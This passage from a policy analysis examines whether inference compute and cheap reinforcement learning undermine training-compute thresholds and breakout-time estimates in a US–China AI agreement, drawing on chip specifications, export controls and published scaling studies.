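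The last row is the least certain. Villalobos and Atkinson based it on a program that wrote many solutions to coding problems, and they extrapolated to twice the range of their data. On an easier mathematics test, the gains stopped. When the coding program could submit only ten of its solutions, about 28 times the inference replaced ten times the training, and adding more inference replaced no more training. The estimates also predate o1, so they describe models not trained to reason at length.

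### Ord's rule and a newer estimate

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, summarises the early work as showing that ten times the inference can be worth three to ten times the pretraining. His rule of thumb takes a value inside that range:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten of pretraining + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra inference.

For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 (10⁴) times the normal inference, this gives

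24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8,

and 10²⁶·⁸ is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord rounds it up to 10²⁷. Even without the rounding, the model would perform like one trained with six times California's threshold.

The most recent estimate comes from a MIRI fellowship project, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), which collected published test results and grouped the models by training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,000. These token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 powers of ten, which makes inference a slightly better substitute than Ord assumed. The post gives the difference as 1.4 powers of ten, which would match Ord's 0.7 almost exactly.

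Replacing training compute with inference compute looks even better when measured in FLOP, because a smaller model uses less computation for each token. A training run ten times as large typically produces a model with about three times as many parameters. If so, the smaller model uses 14 times as many tokens but less than five times as many FLOP. However, the training figures for most closed models are estimates, and the comparison mixes models of different ages and designs.

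The weak point in Ord's example is that it needs a ten-thousandfold increase in tokens, while the GPQA comparison covers only a fourteenfold increase. According to the 2023 estimates, that much extra inference helps only on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise says that training and inference compute can be traded only over a limited range, often a few powers of ten.

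### What larger budgets have bought

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have since tested models with far more inference compute than most evaluations allow. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. On the five sets outside cybersecurity, the models could submit up to 999 answers. In one version of the experiment, they learned after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other they learned only that it had been received.

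AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on software engineering and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, although the limit on the academic questions was 5 million. About 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

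AISI also estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. At the smaller budget, the length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, using twenty times as many tokens lengthened the tasks about as much as 13 months of model progress.

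Extra inference compute compares less favourably in a simulated attack on a company network, where a tenfold increase helped much less than 18 months of better models. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI tested seven models on this network and a second simulated one. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by at most 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Over the 18 months between the oldest model and the newest, the average number of company-network steps completed within 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 to 9.8.

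These results partly depend on a program that checks each answer without error and gives the model the result, which most users don't have. McFadyen and colleagues found that this feedback mattered most on an academic test and a software test, where the model could use it to keep searching. The assumption of accurate feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

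### Where the gains stop

Extra inference helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. According to Ord, two other signs that it will help are that people solve the task by methodical reasoning and that it takes them a long time. Reasoning for longer can't supply a fact the model never learned, but looking the fact up can, and that also uses inference compute. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models retrieve passages from text collections commonly used for pretraining. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, retrieval helped about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute.

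More computation can also fail to help. In mid-2025, ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* listed scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. OpenAI's o3-pro cost $7.55 per puzzle and solved 4.9% of them, while the ordinary o3 cost $0.83 and solved 6.5%. The difference may be chance, but spending nine times as much brought no large improvement. ARC Prize's newer *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models reason for longer.

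Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns to inference compute for models from every half-year examined, and concluded that a given amount of training limits how much inference can add. This is plausible, but the analysis can't establish it. Most of the curves join results from different models, so a weak model that writes a lot can make extra tokens look useless. The curves also leave out repeated attempts with a checker, the method that stays useful over the widest range of inference compute.

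Training a model to reason lets it benefit from more inference compute before its performance plateaus. An ordinary chat model gains little from a hundred times the tokens. Reinforcement learning teaches it to plan, test its ideas and change course, so it can use a larger token budget. AISI found in March 2026 that older models gained less from large budgets than newer ones, and in Ruiloba Portilla's data the budget that gave the best score grew over time on most tests. Under a pretraining cap, someone who runs an old model unchanged may therefore soon reach the limit of what inference compute can add, but a developer can lawfully raise that limit with more post-training.

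The benefit of inference compute still depends on the base model. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open OpenAI models released together, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from a given increase in tokens on a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. The larger model tended to gain more on the harder tests, which suggests that inference is a poorer substitute for training on the hard tasks that would most concern a treaty's members. The calculation used only two reasoning-effort settings for each model, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

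### The cost of one answer

Suppose the 10²⁴ FLOP model has as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3, 37 billion, and normally answers in 1,000 tokens. With 10,000 times the inference it generates 10 million tokens, which take

2 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

One H800 chip would take 36 minutes to do this computation at V3's pretraining speed, or about six hours at a tenth of that speed. At $2 per chip hour, the answer would cost between about $1 and $12. This estimate excludes the compute for attention, which would add a lot if the 10 million tokens formed a single chain of thought but little if they came from thousands of separate attempts.

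For someone with a few important problems, this takes very little compute compared with training. Training a model with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use as much compute as about 800 million such answers. A state could use 100 times as much compute per answer on each of a thousand problems and still use less than a tenth of the compute limit for training the original model.

Wide use is another matter. A service that answered a billion questions a day in this way would need about 25 million H800s, even if they all ran at pretraining speed. Ord compares the two kinds of cost by adding up a model's lifetime computation. With the usual constants, the sum is

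total = 6 × *N* × *D* + post-training + 2 × *N* × *I* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of active parameters, *D* the number of pretraining tokens, *I* the number of tokens per answer and *d* the number of answers. V3's inference overtakes its pretraining after 44 billion ordinary answers of 1,000 tokens, but after only 4.4 million answers at 10,000 times the length.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a developer who expects users to make many attempts at each problem should train a smaller model on more text than the standard recipe recommends. Halving the parameters and doubling the text halves the compute needed for each attempt but leaves the training FLOP unchanged, so a FLOP cap on training does not prevent this.

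The cost of a given level of performance also falls quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that it falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Ruiloba Portilla calculates a median fall of 73-fold a year for one index of tests, but other ways of averaging the same data give anything from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Part of the fall comes from better chips and part from distilling large models into small ones. A treaty that restricted research and froze the largest models would slow the fall.

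Even if answers get cheaper, there may not be enough capacity for wide use, because people also ask for more of them. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

### Whether longer reasoning explains recent progress

Users pay again with every question for the gains a reasoning model gets from longer answers, but the developer pays only once for gains from reinforcement learning that makes each token more useful. Ord tried to separate the two kinds of gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it used and read off what it would have scored with answers as short as the older model's. The improvement over the older model at that length did not depend on longer reasoning.

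| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice problems for AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers in the mathematics comparison used about 30 times as many tokens. Anthropic later disclosed that the two models have the same pretraining loss, which makes Ord's assumption about the starting point more plausible. Ord concludes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that most future gains from this kind of training will also require many more reasoning tokens.

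The split is less clean than it appears in the table. The 45-point gain required both writing 30 times as much and the reinforcement learning that taught the newer model to use the extra length. Ord's data also cover only one change at one company, from no long reasoning to some. He acknowledges that comparing successive generations of reasoning models would be more informative.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that models now use more tokens partly because they do bigger jobs, for which a person would also charge more. It proposes measuring the cost of a model's work as a share of what a person would charge. If that share stays the same as models do longer tasks, they have improved without becoming less economical. AISI's measurements fit this view, since the fewest tokens any model needed for a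 task rose almost in proportion to the time a person would need. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though its charts illustrate the idea with invented data.

Epoch AI adds that newer models can reach the same score with fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Ord's table is therefore good evidence about the first step to reasoning models but weak evidence about later steps.

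### Turning expensive answers into training data

A developer can also use large amounts of inference compute to improve the model itself. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, which alternated between choosing Go moves with a long search and training its neural network to predict the search's choices and the games' results. Ord calls the search step amplification and the training step distillation.

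Ord calculates that AlphaGo Zero completed about 1,160 rounds in 40 days, over 29 million games. Within 72 hours it could beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. Its final rating was 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network alone reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional, because it had learned to pick strong moves that once took a long search to find.

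The loop made the network stronger both with and without search, but it did not make search at inference unnecessary. By the standard rating formula, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

Single rounds of this cycle clearly work for language models, as DeepSeek showed when it fine-tuned V3's base model on checked answers from an earlier stage of R1. Reinforcement learning resembles a continuous version of the cycle, since it trains the model towards its own best attempts.

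There is much less evidence for a long, compounding loop like AlphaGo Zero's. Ord wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a laboratory make the method work for language models, and that this should give people pause. Ruiloba Portilla finds favourable conditions in 2026, with smaller models and much cheaper inference, but no direct evidence of the loop. Distillation is supposed to make the long reasoning unnecessary, so one test of the loop is whether a model improves at a fixed answer length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains at equal length were small. The fall in tokens used on FrontierMath is stronger evidence, but better pretraining could also have caused it.

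The rules of Go determine who has won, so the program could play millions of games without a person judging any of them. Most subjects lack such a clear test, though mathematics and programming come closest to having one. Without a reliable checker, the loop would train each new version on some of the previous version's mistakes. Ord thinks the loop might work only in a few fields, or stop early even in those.

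Where the loop does work, it is hard to say which computation is training. Suppose a developer uses the 10-million-token method to answer 100,000 problems, then fine-tunes the model on the final answers, each 1,000 tokens long. Producing the answers takes about 7.4 × 10²² FLOP, more than 3,000 times the roughly 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP needed for fine-tuning. A rule that counted only the computation that adjusts the model's parameters would miss nearly all of the total, and the fine-tuning would fall far below the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's draft requires approval. The developer could even sell the answers to customers first and decide months later to train on them.

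## What these routes do to breakout estimates

With utilisation written out separately, the usual estimate of breakout time is

breakout time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation).

Take a state with 10,000 H100s that inspectors don't know about. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a good figure for pretraining, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

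10²⁶ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days.

This assumes that the state starts with nothing. In practice any state can download a strong base model, so only post-training remains. Chips are less busy during reinforcement learning. If utilisation falls to 15%, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 77 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 8 days.

All these inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows how much reinforcement learning it would take to turn one of today's base models into a system that a treaty would forbid. The larger run would be more than 50 times the size of R1's whole training, for which the highest estimate is 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The table shows how the results change under different assumptions.

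| Work that remains | FLOP | Utilisation | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 10²⁶ | 40% | 290 days |
| The same, after two years of threefold efficiency gains | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 40% | 32 days |
| Large reinforcement learning run | 10²⁵ | 15% | 77 days |
| The same, with less busy chips | 10²⁵ | 5% | 230 days |
| Smaller reinforcement learning run | 10²⁴ | 15% | 8 days |
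| The same, with less busy chips | 10²⁴ | 5% | 23 days |

DeepSeek's published settings for R1-Zero imply utilisation of 1% to 5%, so 15% assumes a much more efficient operation. At 1%, even the smaller run would take 116 days. A verifier should still plan for 15% or more, because reinforcement-learning software keeps improving.

The FLOP requirement affects the breakout estimate most. The 8-day case needs a hundredth of the computation in the first row, and its lower utilisation offsets only a factor of 2.7 of that reduction. The requirement is also the least certain input, because an inspector can count chips and measure how busy they are but cannot observe how far a given base model is from a forbidden one.

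Negotiators can also run the calculation in reverse to find how many unmonitored chips a state could be allowed. The LessWrong essay on AI breakout time proposed a target of two to three years. A two-year target would allow about 4,000 unmonitored H100s if the state had to train from scratch, about 1,060 if it needed only 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, and about 106 if it needed only 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred H100s fit into a few server racks, so inspectors would have trouble ruling out a hidden cluster of that size.

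### Sixteen chips

MIRI's draft agreement requires monitoring for clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. MIRI admits that clusters that small probably can't be monitored reliably, but argues that even at full speed 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, which might give inspectors time to find them.

The draft's limit on post-training is ten times lower, at 10²³ FLOP. A cheat using the same 16 chips, the largest unmonitored cluster, could reach it in about 73 days at full use, or about 490 days at 15%. R1's 147,000 chip hours would have taken 16 chips a little over a year, though they probably amounted to much less than 10²³ FLOP.

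For a model as large as V3, however, memory would limit a 16-chip cluster before computing time did. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cluster has 1,280. V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 1,340 gigabytes at two bytes each, and ordinary training needs several times more for the corrections and running averages stored for each parameter. Storing the parameters at one byte each would let the cluster run V3, but not train all of it in the normal way. The owner would have to use a smaller model, train only a small set of added parameters, or keep moving data in and out of slower memory.

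A hundred basements with sixteen chips each are more worrying than one. Together, their 1,600 chips could do 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning in 48 days at 15% utilisation, if they could all work on the same model.

### Time that more chips cannot save

Dividing chip hours by the number of chips can underestimate training time. R1's training used 147,000 chip hours, which is less than 15 hours on 10,000 chips. DeepSeek could not have trained it that fast, because each new batch of attempts had to come from a model that had learned from the last one. R1-Zero went through about 650 batches. At about 11 minutes for the longest answers in each batch, that adds up to about five days of waiting, however many chips the developer owns.

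So there is a second limit on breakout time:

breakout time ≥ number of successive batches × time for the longest attempt.

Waiting for the model to finish its attempts adds little time to training on mathematics problems. On the long tasks that developers now want their models to learn, it could add more time than the computation itself. If an attempt at a software project takes four hours and the model needs 1,000 successive batches, the waiting comes to 167 days. Developers can shorten this by cutting off the slowest attempts, by using fewer, larger batches, or by letting training continue while attempts finish, which means that the model sometimes learns from answers an older version wrote. The wait is therefore a flexible limit on training speed, and it matters most to states with enough chips to do the computation in hours or days.

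Experiments before the final run also take time. The scaling study by Khatri and colleagues used 2.7 times as many chip hours as R1's training. A state whose experiments use three times as much computation as its final run would need four times as long, or about 310 days instead of 77. A state that copies a published recipe can skip most of these experiments. It can also run some of them lawfully, below the limits, before it breaks the agreement. These do not add to breakout time, which starts when the state decides to cheat.

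A patient state could also have its training tasks ready on the first day of a breakout. DeepSeek needed millions of simultaneous sandboxes for V4.1-Flash, and a state that wanted a model with an unusual skill would have to build the tasks itself. That work takes skilled people and ordinary processors, which an agreement on AI chips would not restrict, and a collection of software tests or simulated networks also has innocent uses.

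Once the state has a model, it needs chips to run it. A model with V3's 37 billion active parameters needs about 3.7 × 10¹² operations per second to generate 50 tokens per second. At 5% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could run about 135,000 copies at that speed, or about 13,500 copies of a model with ten times as many active parameters. For most purposes, a cluster big enough to train the model is therefore big enough to use it, as long as the state can stop training first. If the state wants to keep improving the model while thousands of copies do research, it has to divide its chips between the two.

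The formula works least well for heavy inference, because a state that runs a permitted model much longer on a few problems has no training to do, so its calculated breakout time is zero. The 10,000 chips in the example could produce about 58,000 answers of 10 million tokens each per day, enough for a serious attempt at a few hundred hard problems. Whether this is a breakout depends on whether the model's answers keep improving at that length and whether the agreement forbids this use.

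### Chips that suit one kind of work

The formula rates a chip by its arithmetic speed, and official counts usually do the same by converting every chip into H100-equivalents. Arithmetic speed is a fair measure for pretraining but a poor one for generating text, where the tighter limit is usually how fast a chip can read the model's parameters from memory. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 projection, counts the world's chips in H100-equivalents but switches to memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI research agents those chips could run.

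The choice matters a great deal for China. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under earlier American export rules that limited arithmetic speed, but gave it fast memory. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The Ascend 910C was Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025. The table uses the makers' specifications.

| Chip | Peak speed (10¹⁵ operations per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | H100-equivalents by arithmetic | H100-equivalents by memory speed |
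|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 3.35 | 1 | 1 |
| H200 | 0.99 | 4.8 | 1 | 1.4 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | about 1 |

An H20 is about a seventh as fast as an H100 at pretraining, but slightly faster at generating text when memory is the bottleneck. A million H20s would ordinarily count as 150,000 H100-equivalents, though they could generate as much text as 1.2 million H100s. The advantage is smaller for models like V3, whose attention mechanism needs extra arithmetic on long texts.

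Reinforcement learning consists mostly of generating rollouts, so a developer can run those on H20s and keep its better chips for updating the model. Suppose a run takes 100,000 H100-hours, of which 80,000 go to rollouts. Ten thousand H100s would finish it in ten hours. A mixed cluster of 2,000 H100s and about 6,700 H20s would take the same time if the two groups could work simultaneously. Measured by arithmetic speed, the mixed cluster is equivalent to only 3,000 H100s, so a verifier who relied on that measure would underestimate its capacity for this run by a factor of more than three.

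Scattered chips are also more useful for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Pretraining needs very fast links between all its chips, but chips that generate rollouts only need to receive the latest version of the model and send back text. At one byte per parameter, V3 is 671 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can deliver in about nine minutes. DeepSeek's rollout chips needed a new version only every 18 minutes on average. A hundred sites with ordinary commercial connections could therefore generate rollouts while one better-connected site did the training. Each small site would still need enough memory to hold the model, which 16 H100s have.

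Inference on separate problems needs no links between sites. An inspector who looks only for large, tightly connected groups of modern chips will miss capacity that a cheat could use for either route.

### The chips that the United States and China have

The AI 2027 forecast projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, which would put it at around 50 million at the end of 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American export controls, estimates that the United States will have six to seven times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese companies can use. If the two countries held all 50 million, a ratio of six to one would give China about 7 million. Other countries hold some too, so 5 million for China and 30 million for the United States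 are reasonable round figures. They combine an old forecast for 2026 with a ratio for 2027, and could easily be wrong by half.

At that scale, the 10,000 chips in the worked examples are one in 500 of China's stock and one in 3,000 of America's. Audits are far too inaccurate to detect so small a shortfall. Even the company audits that Dean and Larsen propose, with extra measures against cheating, would have an error of about 6%. Across China's stock, that is 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning in under three days at 15% utilisation, plus any time the sequential limit adds. Dean and Larsen designed their method to slow companies down, and a 6% error is tolerable for that purpose. An agreement that depended on a long breakout time would need another way to find the missing chips.

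Rhodium Group's ratio includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and a chip's location affects breakout. A data centre in Malaysia might help a Chinese developer train a model in secret, but the operator or the American government could cut off the developer's access once the cheating was discovered, while chips inside China would keep working.

American rules now try to close the rental route. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued an interim rule in November 2026. BIS (2026) says its purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping the chips themselves. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, it has three main parts:

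- Data centres need a licence for advanced chips that they use to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.
- Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls, which makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made abroad.

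A few days later the Commerce Department also added seven firms in Southeast Asia to its list of restricted companies. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

Rhodium Group estimates that firm enforcement against remote access and smuggling, and ending the licences that let China buy H200s, would raise the American advantage in computing power in 2027 from six times to twelve times. If the American stock is about the same in both cases, those three channels supply roughly half of the computing power that Chinese companies would have without these measures. Losing that half would double every Chinese time in the tables above. That delay is useful, but a strong base model shortens the same times by a factor of 37 in the 8-day example.

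Smuggled chips are another difficulty because they may not be on anyone's list. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traces restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia, and the owners of a $4.6 billion chip importer. Kondi works for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. An agreement that began with each side declaring its chips would need a way to find chips that a government had never counted or had preferred not to count.

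After 2027 the main question is how many chips China can make. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing wants 80% of the chips in the new network to be domestic by 2028 but may not be able to produce enough. In Rhodium Group's scenario of firm enforcement, the American advantage in 2030 is 17-fold if Chinese production grows slowly and 5-fold if it grows fast. If the United States instead makes deals that let China rent American chips through American companies, the advantage is 5-fold with slow growth and 3-fold with fast growth. An agreement signed in the meantime would have to cover chip factories, or the breakout time it provided would shrink as the factories expanded.

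### Whether reinforcement learning narrows the gap

People sometimes argue that cheap reinforcement learning helps China catch up, because it needs few chips, while heavy inference helps the United States stay ahead, because it needs many. The formula supports the first half for any fixed goal. Suppose each country secretly uses 1% of its chips:

| Work | United States (300,000 chips) | China (50,000 chips) | Difference |
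|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining at 40% | 10 days | 58 days | 48 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning at 15% | 3 days | 15 days | 13 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning at 15% | 6 hours | 1.5 days | 1.3 days |

With one-sixth of the chips, China always takes six times as long, but the smaller the job, the less the delay matters. Both countries have the same wait for long attempts to finish, which erases the smallest differences. If some level of ability is dangerous in itself, and a modest reinforcement learning run can reach it, a six-to-one advantage in chips gives the United States very little warning.

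A sixfold advantage in computation matters more in an open race, where each side trains as much as it can. Gains from reinforcement learning grow with the logarithm of computation, so a sixfold disadvantage is always 0.78 of a tenfold step. In the chart that OpenAI published with o1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about 16 points on a mathematics contest, so a developer with a sixth of the computation would have scored about 13 points lower. That shortfall stays the same however little computation the first steps took, so a small amount of reinforcement learning brings a follower close to the leader only while the leader is training much less than it could.

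For inference, the chart's slope was about 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, which would put the same developer about 23 points behind if both devoted all their chips to one set of problems. This is the strongest case for the claim that inference widens the gap, but the situation is unusual. A state with a few important problems can give each one as much computation as the model can use, and extra chips bring no advantage once the gains level off. It can also wait six times as long for results. The American advantage is clearest in the total work the models can do, because six times the chips can run six times as many research agents or answer six times as many customers.

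The H20s weaken this half of the argument. China probably has a larger share of the world's memory bandwidth than of its arithmetic capacity, and how much larger depends on how many H20s it has. So a six-to-one gap in H100-equivalents may be noticeably smaller for inference.

#### How far behind Chinese models are

Public models give some evidence on how chips translate into ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

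Other measures give longer delays. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind on the length of tasks they can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, where the leading open model is GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could lengthen the delay to nine months. Raschka adds that American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so all these figures may understate China's distance from the true frontier.

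Chinese models are three to nine months behind, a shorter lag than the difference in hardware would suggest. If the stock of chips grows 2.25-fold a year, a country with a sixth as many chips is about 2.2 years behind in hardware. Something other than chips is making up most of the difference. Reinforcement learning is one candidate, since Chinese developers have adopted it heavily and publish their methods.

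Distillation is another possible explanation for the short lag. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The Republicans who wrote it have a political interest in that conclusion, but the gains from distillation in DeepSeek's own experiments make it believable. The lag figures can't separate the effect of distillation from that of reinforcement learning. They also can't show that reinforcement learning has narrowed the gap, since Meta's Llama 3.1, an ordinary American chat model from 2024, was only 71 days behind at release.

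Once an agreement began, a Chinese project that had relied on distilling American models would have no better ones to learn from, while one that had relied on its own reinforcement learning would lose nothing.

Either way, the three-month gap means both countries would enter an agreement with excellent base models. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so every other country with enough chips to run it would have one too. The shorter times, for post-training alone, are therefore the relevant ones for an agreement signed now.

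### Published estimates of secret projects

The best-known estimates of how much computing power a state could hide come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. A discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, which the group posted the day after the scenario, quotes the main result. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and did so competently, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, with no discount for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

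These numbers are large because the world's stock would be much larger by then. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents, and legal AI research uses about half of the total. The group expects such a project to progress slowly because it has far less computing power than everyone else.

The secret project has plenty of chips for runs like those in the worked examples. At 15% utilisation, 1.5 million H100s could do 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning in about five days. Even 200,000, or 0.1% of the scenario's stock, would need only 39 days. The project would have enough chips for a reinforcement learning run of any size that developers have disclosed, but too few if a dangerous system needed something like 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size of the run in Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*. That estimate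 is for an open national effort with about 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days. It implies that each chip sustains about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which an H100 can reach only with lower-precision numbers. At 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, the secret project's 1.5 million chips would take almost 16 years to do the same amount of work.

The AI Futures Project's estimate covers reinforcement learning and inference in the sense that it counts all hidden chips, whatever they are used for. However, converting this hardware estimate into a time still requires a guess at the FLOP required. Counting in H100-equivalents also hides the difference between a stock of H20s and a stock of H100s. MIRI does give a time, 730 days, but it applies to the 10²⁴ limit on a whole training run and doesn't account for a model the cheat already has. Epoch AI's calculation is for one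 very large run, so it doesn't show what a smaller run could add to an existing model.

An agreement's other provisions affect how quickly a state could act. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could pause progress almost at once by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, which would leave every chip switched on and connected. If China followed the same rule and then openly abandoned it, its 5 million H100-equivalents could in principle do 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning in under four hours, so the main limit on speed would be the time that long attempts take to finish. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, is more concerned about secret violations, and argues that the way around almost any limit on AI research is to do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors effectively.

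The secret project's other resource is knowledge. In the discussion under the post, the AI Futures Project replies to a critic that algorithms, unlike computing power, spread to secret projects. The scenario therefore lets legal AI improve mainly through more chips and holds back better methods. This is a sensible response to post-training that takes little compute, where a good method can help far more than extra hardware. But the critic also asks what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden methods itself. This would be easiest in post-training, because so many useful experiments there are small. If the project with 200,000 chips got the same result with a tenth of the computation, it would need about four days instead of 39.
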